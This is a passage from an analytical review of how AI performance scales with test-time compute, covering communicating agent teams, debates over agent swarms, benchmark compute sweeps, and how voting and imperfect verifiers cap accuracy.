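In real work, unlike in the milestone model, an agent may lose a finding when it summarises its earlier text, or keep a false one and build on it. The findings may also differ in difficulty. If one of the five takes a hundred times as long as the others, nearly all the compute goes into finding that one, and the curve looks almost like the curve for blind retrying. A task with many steps therefore doesn't necessarily give increasing returns over a useful range of budgets.

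### Agents that share their findings

Communicating agents can use one another's findings, unlike independent parallel runs. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) applies the milestone model to this difference. Independent agents succeed when one of them makes all m findings by itself. In a team of k agents, each finding is shared with everyone, so findings arrive at rate kλ, and the average time to finish falls from m/λ for one agent to m/(kλ).

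On a problem with five findings, a team of five agents with 1.6/λ units of compute each succeeds 90% of the time. Five independent agents with the same compute succeed 11% of the time. One agent with all 8/λ units would also succeed 90% of the time, so in this model a team matches a single long run in a fifth of the time. Park and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and don't claim that real agents make findings at a constant rate.

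Park and colleagues ran their main experiment on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid-world games that come without instructions. Each game has six to ten levels, and an agent has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. The experimenters gave three or five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 a shared folder and told each copy to claim a different approach. The agents posted their results and failures to a common log and a scoreboard. They had no leader or assigned roles, and were told to adopt another agent's approach only after it had clearly done better. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra clear these games easily, so Park and colleagues chose a weaker model to leave room for improvement.

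The experiment used 64 single agents on each of 25 games, and 20 teams of each size. A game counted as solved if any agent cleared every level.

| Group | Games solved |
|---|---|
| 3 independent agents | 1.4% |
| 3 communicating agents | 4.6% |
| 13 independent agents | 4.7% |
| 5 independent agents | 2.2% |
| 5 communicating agents | 8.0% |
| 33 independent agents | 8.1% |

Park and colleagues summarise this as a team of k agents matching 4k independent agents, but the actual ratio of independent agents to team members was 4.3 for teams of three and 6.6 for teams of five.

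The teams of five solved only four of the 25 games even once. Their success rates on those four were 100%, 65%, 20% and 15%, compared with 40%, 0%, 8% and 8% for five independent agents. Each 8% figure is based on one success in 64 single-agent runs, so the estimate that matching a team takes 33 independent agents depends heavily on those two successes. With one more solo success on each of those two games, the estimate would have been about 21. The teams' 65% on LP85 is harder to attribute to luck, because all 64 single agents failed that game.

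Counting agents understates the teams' compute, because the teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But the pools of 13 and 33 independent agents still used 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams they matched. Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of actions on LP85 and one other game. It peaked at 10% on LP85, where the team reached 65%, and never finished the other game. Under the milestone model, the single agent and the team would have tied. One possible reason for the gap is that a single agent gets stuck in one approach, while the team starts with five. The gap may not be typical, because these two games were chosen because communication helped on them.

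As the milestone model implies, teams gained most on the longest stretches of progress. Teams of five led by a factor of 1.2 at getting within five levels of the end and by a factor of 3.6 at finishing the game, but their lead nearly disappeared at one depth in between.

In a second task, agents packed irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, and a program scored every attempt. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945 in three hours, and the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its version was too slow to help. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the description in the log and made it fast enough to use. A third extended it to also count contact with the sides of the rectangle.

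Independent agents did better than communicating agents when compute was scarce. On ARC-AGI-3, they stayed ahead until about 400,000 output tokens per agent, because communicating agents spend tokens on coordination before it improves their results. When five agents on LP85 had to share the action budget of one agent, none got past the first level, and a single agent with the same total budget did better.

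Communication also didn't help on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Pairs of communicating agents solved 60.7% of the tasks, and two independent agents solved 62.4%. The benchmark's official checks run only after the agents have finished, so an agent often can't tell whether another's partial result is worth keeping. In the milestone model, such a task has only one checkable finding (m = 1), so sharing brings no advantage. The comparison also favoured the independent agents, because they could submit two results while each pair had to agree on one. With 89 tasks and so few runs, the 1.7-point difference may be due to chance.

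The experiment is better evidence that agents benefit from sharing than that teams get increasing returns. One agent alone solved about 0.5% of the games. Going from one agent to three added about four percentage points, and going from three to five added 3.4. That second step also raised the teams' output from about 8 million tokens to 24 million, so tripling the tokens multiplied the score by only 1.7. The growing ratio that Park and colleagues report compares the team with independent agents, so it can grow even while the team's own returns diminish.

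### Naam's case against agent swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the main benefit of large groups of agents is speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Naam finds that the measured gains from 100 agents are far lower than forecasts of runaway AI progress assume, and that the gap grows to orders of magnitude when the measurements are extrapolated to a billion agents. Naam calls these "among the strongest diminishing returns we've looked at", but grants that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing the work could change the results.

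The results on LP85 suggest that adding agents can bring more than speed. Five communicating agents usually solved a game on which 64 isolated agents failed, and one agent given five times as many actions still did worse than the five. Speed and ability are also hard to distinguish when a run has a deadline. In the milestone model, a single agent could eventually do everything a team does, but at a fixed running time the team's success rate can be 90% when the single agent's is a few per cent.

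Other results support Naam's view. Teams of five never solved 21 of the 25 games, and a newer model clears the benchmark easily, so a better model helped far more than four extra agents. Park and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on agents that look for software vulnerabilities. Agents that coordinated found more vulnerabilities than agents that worked independently, but they also searched more widely and used more tokens. Within the same search area, the cost per vulnerability was about the same.

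Naam's claim concerns hundreds to billions of agents, but the experiment stopped at five. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents at once to solve a very hard problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, so a swarm can produce a major result. Measuring how much the swarm's size contributed would require runs on the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents.

The limit on how much research effort can be used at once may not be fixed. Standard economic models of research already allow for diminishing returns to adding researchers, but Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that forecasts also need to estimate how quickly technology raises this limit. For example, a shared log that lets agents build on one another's results raises it slightly.

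In the milestone model, how far such improvements go could depend on how many agents work independently. Agents that read the same log may converge on the same idea and duplicate one another's work. If k agents behave like only g independent groups, findings arrive at rate gλ, and the other k − g agents use compute without adding speed. A thousand agents running a thousand different searches would finish a thousand times faster than one agent, but only ten times faster if they settled into ten groups. Park and colleagues tried to prevent this by making each agent claim a distinct approach and keep some variation after adopting another agent's approach. That may be easy with three or five agents, but a very large team could run out of approaches that are both different and promising.

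## Measured curves on hard problems and benchmarks

The curve for a single problem should look different when a model retries blindly than when its work builds on itself, but telling the two apart takes repeated runs at several compute budgets. Evaluators have rarely done this on hard problems. Most published curves average over a whole benchmark, and some cover only two or three budgets.

### OpenAI's unit-distance chart

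The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for infinitely many values of n and some fixed δ above zero. A refinement by the mathematician Will Sawin gives δ = 0.014.

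OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. After verifying the proof, it measured how often its models solved this one problem with different amounts of test-time compute, and published a chart of the results. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, discusses an OpenAI curve, probably the same one, that plots success against the number of reasoning tokens. Rybin compares it with independent attempts and finds that doubling the length of reasoning helps more than doubling the number of attempts.

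If so, the slope of the hazard plot is above 1 on this problem. That would be evidence of increasing returns on a hard problem, and a mix of tasks can't explain the slope because there is only one task.

Some of the slope may reflect the argument's length. Rybin reports that OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning ran to 120 pages, and assumes that the full text was 20 times longer, or one to two million tokens. That many tokens would cost at most $100 at the highest running cost Rybin knows of. A run with far fewer tokens could hardly have finished such an argument, however good its ideas. The success rate would then rise steeply near that length and perhaps much more slowly beyond it.

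OpenAI also drew the curve only after a model had solved the problem, so the curve had to rise above zero somewhere. Other problems in the collection might have given flat lines at zero over the same budgets. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5-Pro, another OpenAI model, solves about 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt, and suspects that this mostly reflects a few problems within reach rather than a 0.4% chance on every problem. In that case, about one problem in 250 would have a rising curve. Even if success on that problem rose from 0% to 50%, the average over all 250 would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

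OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem, in which about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, gives only one point on a curve. One success in one run is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The run also doesn't show whether half the time would have been enough.

### AISI's sweeps

McFadyen and colleagues measured the broadest set of curves. Their main experiment covers three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five runs it learned whether each submitted answer was correct, and in the other five it learned only that the answer had been received. The curves plot average score against total tokens on a log axis.

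For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues also estimated the budget that published evaluations typically use and measured how much the score rose between that budget and their own cap. The gains are hard to compare directly because some budget ranges are much wider than others, so the last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in its range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Budget range (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
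|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64 thousand to 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16 thousand to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

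McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little left to gain beyond typical budgets. That fits the SWE-Bench Pro results, but scores on Terminal-Bench rose little mainly because the budget increased by only 37%. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add almost as much as on FrontierMath. The starting budget of 7.3 million tokens was also already high, since it corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes.

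In its post on the same research, AISI reports larger gains from a lower starting point. Raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and raising it from one million to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam. These are probably relative increases, because the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by only 11.9 points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. A rise from about 34% to 41.7%, the average at the cap, would be a relative gain of 22%.

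McFadyen and colleagues add data from two sets of security tasks. In the first, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must find a hidden string, for example by exploiting a website or breaking a cipher. All ten curves were still rising at the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI found that models needed budgets of at least 10 million tokens to solve around 8% of these tasks, or about six, and that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million.

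In an earlier AISI analysis of cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which gives a straight line when the budget is plotted on a log axis. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that more data could shift the curves and plateaus.

The second set is one long task, *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Five models each had five runs of up to 100 million tokens. The score is the share of steps completed. Three models were still improving at the token cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off early in the attack. Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off at a high score below the maximum.

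Giving partial credit for completed steps changes the shape of the curve. In the milestone model, where an agent makes findings at a constant rate, the average number of completed steps rises linearly with compute until the agent nears the end. The chance of completing all the steps stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. Partial credit therefore reveals early progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss, and its curve bends less.

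### Where the curves went flat

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and the next 600-fold budget increase added almost nothing. On Humanity's Last Exam, none levelled off before 64,000 tokens, but most had by 5 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first, while the newer ones mostly kept improving up to the cap. On Terminal-Bench, all six were still improving.

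The plateaus partly reflect when the models stopped working. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run early if the model submitted three or more answers in a row that a second model judged to be equivalent. Without feedback, the runs ended as follows:

| Benchmark | Ended because the model repeated its answer | Used the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 100% | 0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98.1% | 1.9% |
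| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.5% | 34.5% |

None of the HealthBench runs without feedback used its full budget of 10 million tokens. The flat curve shows that the models soon settled on an answer, but it is little evidence of how well they would have done if they had worked on the question for millions of tokens. Terminal-Bench, where a third of the runs used the whole budget, is also the benchmark on which every model was still improving.

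Feedback about correctness made some runs last longer. On Humanity's Last Exam, it raised the gain beyond the typical budget from 8.3 to 15.5 points, and models needed about 13 submissions for most of their improvement. On the other benchmarks, the gain was nearly the same with and without feedback. AISI suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. The models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so they relied on the evaluator's feedback to check their answers. In practice, someone who asks a model such a question usually doesn't know the answer and so can't give that feedback.

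Most published scores are hard to place on any of these curves. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources reporting results on the benchmarks, including papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements, and 42 gave no token limit.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues also asked how newer models improve on older ones. They define reach as the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, reliability as its success rate on those tasks, and efficiency as the number of output tokens it needs to solve them. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model, at average task difficulty.

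| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | −32% (not significant) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | +7% (not significant) |
| HealthBench | +10 points | +1 point (not significant) | −49% |

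McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly through reach and reliability, because efficiency improved less consistently. On the security tasks, though, the newest model needed only a quarter of the tokens. Reach and reliability changed most on FrontierMath, but these estimates are rough because they come from only twelve problems.

A token cap also makes reach and efficiency hard to separate. If an older model needs 80 million tokens to solve a task and a newer one needs 20 million, then under a cap of 50 million only the newer model succeeds. The task counts as a gain in reach, even though the older model could have solved it with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the efficiency analysis on tasks that every model solved and found similar results, but that check leaves out the tasks whose token requirements fell from above the cap to below it. Some of the measured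 gain in reach may therefore come from curves that shifted left rather than from higher ceilings.

Newer models also have steeper curves on some benchmarks. For each model, McFadyen and colleagues measured the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens, starting from the point where it first solved 5% of the tasks. They then calculated the rank correlation between slope and release date, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly. It was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 0.6 on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but between −0.07 and 0.2 on the other three. With six models, two unrelated rankings would reach 0.6 about 7% of the time, so only the capture-the-flag result, from ten models, is clear.

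A steeper curve is also different from an accelerating one. If one model gains five points from every tenfold increase in compute and its successor gains ten, the gap between them widens with more compute, but both curves are straight on a log axis. Comparing the two at a small compute budget therefore understates the gap at larger budgets. AISI's estimates of the length of task that models can complete also grow with the budget. Progress is uneven across tasks, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of them, depending on the benchmark.

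### Gains by difficulty

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg et al., 2026) tested whether hard questions benefit more from compute than easy ones. The study used Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The model first answered each question 20 times with an ordinary chain of thought. Questions it got right more than 75% of the time counted as easy, those below 25% as hard, and the rest as medium.

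Wunderlich and colleagues then spent up to 20 times as much compute per question, using four methods. Self-consistency takes a majority vote among separate answers. Self-refinement has the model criticise and rewrite its own answer. In debate, several copies of the model revise their answers after reading one another's. In mixture of agents, several copies write drafts, later layers combine them into new drafts, and a final call produces the answer. The table shows average accuracy across the methods.

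| Compute, as a multiple of one chain of thought | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| 1–5 | 95.6% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 | 95.4% | 60.4% | 14.7% |
| 10–15 | 96.0% | 62.1% | 14.2% |
| 15–20 | 96.6% | 61.5% | 17.4% |

Hard questions gained 9.0 points, medium ones 8.5 and easy ones 2.2. The order reverses if the vertical axis shows the share of errors removed, which was 39% on easy questions, 18% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. Easy questions had little room to gain points, while most hard questions remained unsolved at the largest budget.

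More than half of the gain on hard questions came from the first increase in compute. The final rise of 3.2 points may only reflect better methods at the largest budgets rather than renewed acceleration, because each row averages a different set of methods and settings. Some of the gain may also come from how the questions were sorted. With 20 answers per question, a few medium questions will have landed in the hard group through bad luck, and the model would do better on those at the next attempt even without extra compute.

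The point at which gains levelled off depended on the method. The baseline was 64.3% across all questions. Self-consistency reached 68.7% and levelled off at about ten answers, while debate reached 70.0% and levelled off at four agents. The mixture of agents reached 71.4% and was still improving at the largest setting, five models in four layers. Self-refinement did worse than a single chain of thought despite using more compute. A user who had tried only self-consistency could have wrongly attributed the plateau to the model rather than to voting.

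### Budgets of days and billions of tokens

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests agents with far larger budgets. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters and bioinformatics tools. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. An earlier version had no time limit, and a single run on one of its largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600.

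Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%, and The Decoder reported that every model still failed the most complex tasks.

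MirrorCode shows that agents can put very large budgets to use, but a solve rate at one budget cap doesn't show how quickly success rises at smaller budgets. The programs are also open source, so models have probably seen many of them in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models solved some programs that passed the screen and failed to solve some that didn't. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but can't rule out some effect. A model that partly remembers a program needs fewer tokens than it would for an unfamiliar one of the same size.

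Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tracks progress over days on an open-ended task. Agents try to train a small language model faster by improving its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. Prime Intellect made 153 runs with 18 models and scored each run by how much of the gap to the human record it closed. Anthropic's Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after 24 hours and 82% after 8.7 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from about 19% to 36% in 6.1 days.

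Both models roughly doubled their first-day result by working six to nine times as long, an elasticity of about 0.3 to 0.4. These are each model's best results, so a typical run would achieve less. Later improvements may be harder to find than early ones, in which case the falling returns are due to the task as much as to the agents. With two readings per model, we can't tell whether progress was slowing steadily or had stopped by the end.

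### FrontierML

FrontierML, a benchmark from Induction Labs, measures budgets in dollars. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 481*, an agent gets 12 hours on an ordinary computer and $10, $50 or $200 to spend, and has to produce a working machine-learning model. The 21 tasks cover areas such as language-model training, vision and games. The agent chooses its own data and design, and Induction Labs tests the model on examples the agent has not seen.

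EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with a $10 budget, 52.4 with $50, and 58.8 with $200. The gains of 7.0 and 6.4 points correspond to 10.0 and 10.6 points per tenfold increase in budget, so the curve is almost exactly a straight line on a log axis. The gain per extra dollar, however, falls from 0.175 points to 0.043.

As the budget rose from $10 to $200, Opus 5.5 gained 13.4 points, a human researcher gained 10.1 (from 56.0 to 66.1), and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, gained 4.1 (from 25.5 to 29.6). The human's lead over Opus 5.5 shrank from 10.6 points to 7.3. Over this range, the results don't match METR's expectation that people pull ahead as budgets grow, although $200 is small compared with the cost of a researcher's time.

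The agent can spend the wallet on training compute, data and calls to other models. METR's fuller accounting would include this spending because the agent uses it to do the task, but including it makes the curve hard to compare with curves that count only the agent's own tokens. With $200, an agent can train a larger model or train it for longer, so some of the gain is the usual improvement from more training.

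### The curves side by side

None of the averaged curves clearly accelerates on a log axis. The best evidence of acceleration comes from the unit-distance problem, where longer reasoning apparently beat independent retries. For several benchmarks, the published gains were measured at too few budgets or on too few tasks to show that the curve bends up or down.

| Curve | Horizontal axis | Did it accelerate? | Had it flattened when measurement stopped? |
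|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance problem | Reasoning tokens, in doublings | Probably: Rybin finds it rises faster than retrying | Rybin mentions no plateau |
| Capture-the-flag | Tokens, log | No, roughly straight | No, for all ten models |
| *The Last Ones* | Tokens, log | Unclear | For two of five models |
| Terminal-Bench | Tokens, log | Unclear | No, for all six models |
| FrontierMath | Tokens, log | Unclear, with only 12 problems | For the older models |
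| Humanity's Last Exam | Tokens, log | No, it slowed | For most models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Tokens, log | No, it slowed | Nearly |
| HealthBench | Tokens, log | No, flat from 16,000 tokens | Yes, for all six models |
| MMLU-Pro, hard questions | Multiples of one chain of thought | No, most of the gain came first | Voting and debate had, the mixture of agents had not |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Days, linear | No, it slowed | Unclear |
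| FrontierML, Claude Opus 5.5 | Dollars, log | No, roughly straight | No |

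## Plateaus caused by choosing the wrong answer

Several of the curves above show coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct, but a user needs a single answer. Without a reliable way to check the attempts, the system has to pick one by voting or scoring, and the accuracy of its picks can level off while coverage keeps rising.

### When the most common answer is wrong

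Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote is right 32% of the time with 5 votes, 25% with 11 and 2% with 101, while coverage rises from 92% to 99.6% to practically 100%. If the wrong answers varied and none appeared more than 10% of the time, the right answer would be the most common one, and the vote's accuracy would approach 100% as votes were added.

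With enough votes, each answer's share approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the vote settles on the most probable answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that voting therefore has a ceiling equal to the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. They measured it on 500 competition mathematics problems that a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, had attempted 256 times each. Coverage reached 88%, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 votes. The right answer won more than half the votes on only 20% of the problems. On the other 25%, it won without a majority because the errors were scattered across different answers.

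The vote settles quickly when one answer is far ahead. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimates that when two answers each have a probability near one half, identifying the more common one with 95% confidence takes about 4/d² votes, where d is the difference between their probabilities. A difference of ten percentage points takes 400 votes, and a difference of one point takes 40,000. A voting curve that looks flat can therefore still drift up or down as votes settle on questions where the top two answers are nearly tied.

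*Scaling over Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) models voting with the retry formula multiplied by a maximum score. This fits a curve that rises and levels off. But the retry formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct, so it can't explain where the voting ceiling lies or why extra votes sometimes hurt.

Changing which answer wins the vote can raise the ceiling. One way is to weight each vote by the score of a reward model, a model trained to rate answers. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) finds that this raises the ceiling if the reward model rates correct solutions higher on average. Another way is to mix models that make different mistakes. In *Best-of-∞* (2025), Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada estimate that with unlimited votes two open models would score 90.0% and 73.0% on the 2025 AIME exam, and a weighted mixture of them would score 93.3%. The exam has 30 problems,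 so the mixture's advantage over the better model is one problem. Making the answers more varied is less reliable. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that any chance of producing the right answer helps coverage, but voting improves only if the right answer becomes the most common one.

Selecting text by the model's own probabilities can also fail. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested it with eight open models on mathematics and science questions. Keeping more partial answers used more compute, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. For two of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the search kept more than two partial answers.

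### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Suppose a system returns the first attempt that a verifier accepts. Each attempt is correct with probability q. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f.

An attempt ends the search with a right answer with probability q·t and with a wrong answer with probability (1 − q)·f. Otherwise the search continues, and the next attempt has the same probabilities. Once the search ends, the chance that the returned answer is right is therefore

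ceiling = q·t ÷ (q·t + (1 − q)·f).

With a budget of N attempts, the search may also end without an accepted answer. If s = q·t + (1 − q)·f is the chance that the verifier accepts a given attempt, then

chance of returning a right answer = ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for a system that makes all N attempts and picks at random among the accepted ones. The table shows a problem with q = 1% and a verifier that accepts every right answer (t = 100%) and 1% of wrong ones (f = 1%).

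| Attempts | Coverage | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.5% | 43.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 0.0% |

About half of the returned answers are right at every budget. More attempts raise the chance that the system returns an answer, but not the chance that a returned answer is right.

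The ceiling is easier to understand as odds:

odds that an accepted answer is right = q/(1 − q) × t/f.

The verifier in the table multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 100. The ceiling is therefore 92% on a problem with q = 10%, about 50% at q = 1%, 9% at q = 0.1% and 1% at q = 0.01%. Harder problems have lower ceilings, and a larger budget can't raise them. To keep the ceiling at 50% when q falls from 1% to 0.1%, the verifier would have to accept wrong answers about a tenth as often.

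Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If t falls to 50% in the example, the ceiling falls from 50% to 34%. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, the ceiling is 100% for any t above zero, and false rejections only increase the number of attempts needed.

The ceiling is hard to see from the curve at small budgets. Iyengar proves that when the verifier accepts every right answer, the success rate is at most N·f below coverage. In the table, the success rate and coverage differ by only 0.4 points after ten attempts. In a simulation with an imperfect verifier, a power law fitted to the first 32 attempts kept rising, and its predictions for up to 8,192 attempts were off by 7.6 points on average.

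Other systems score every attempt and return the one with the highest score. That score tends to rise with more attempts, so the level at which accuracy plateaus depends on how often the very highest-scoring answers are right. If the scoring model gives a few wrong answers the highest scores, more attempts make it more likely that the system returns one of them.

### How large the gap is

In 2024, Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per problem from Llama 3 8B Instruct on competition mathematics. Between 100 and 10,000 answers, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the best method based on voting or a reward model improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. These methods levelled off within several hundred answers. The attempts contained information that a better verifier could have used. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on easier problems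 and found more than 90% of them sound.

Tests for computer code have a similar problem when they are incomplete. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests from two sets of short programming tasks as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's function also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

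Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones also grew with the number of attempts. Easy tasks ended early, so later acceptances came increasingly from hard tasks, where an accepted program is less likely to be correct. If returning a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even with free compute.

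Iyengar's results and the finding about weak models can both be true because the two studies measure different rates. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, while the other finding concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong. On one of the same task sets, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler and so pass more often, but it makes far fewer of them. If the weak model were right 5% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 22% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

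Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research compared nine models on eight tasks in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025). They reported the average score of five attempts and the score of the best attempt, which measures coverage because it assumes a perfect verifier. Every model scored higher when they counted only the best attempt, and they concluded that better verifiers could bring further gains.

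How much of that gain a user could get depends on the task. On logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 61.8% and had a best-of-five score of 85.8%. A short program can check each solution, so a user could get the higher score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o averaged 48.1% and had a best-of-five score of 74.2%. Each question has four options, and five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time, so the higher score is little evidence that GPT-4o could have worked out the answers.

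Balachandran and colleagues also gave GPT-4o up to 256 calls on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. Accuracy rose from 42% to 95% on an easy set of problems but did not improve significantly on a hard set. A program can measure every valid route the model proposes and keep the shortest, so choosing the wrong answer can't explain the flat curve on the hard set. The model rarely or never found the shortest route for those problems.

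The gap remains for newer agents. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare complete agent runs and pick the best. For each task, it chose from five GPT-5.5 runs on Terminal-Bench V2, and from three runs, each by a different model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

| Benchmark | Average run | Selected run | At least one run correct |
|---|---|---|---|
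| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Selection captured 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, the selected runs beat the best of the three models by only 1.4 points. Many of the choices were close. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applied this scoring method, with a newer model as the judge, to 36 Terminal-Bench tasks where some runs had succeeded and others failed. The median gap in scores was 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 14 tasks had gaps below 0.02.

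A better verifier can raise the plateau without changing the model making the attempts. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that its agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. When a verifier chose among eight attempts, the score rose to 68.2% with the new verifier and to 59.4% and 59.6% with two older ones. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found a similar spread between three methods of choosing among 16 attempts by another model, which scored 40.6%, 37.1% and 35.0%. A curve that flattens at 59% with one verifier is therefore weak evidence about the model's limits.

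### Why checking again may not help

A system can also spend compute checking each answer several times. In the odds formula, this raises the ceiling only if it increases t/f. Repeated checks remove random errors but not mistakes that the checks share.

Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio t/f stayed at about 1.8, so the judges barely improved the odds however often the system asked them. The final score changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, the extra judgements reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the score by 4.8 points with 64 candidate answers.

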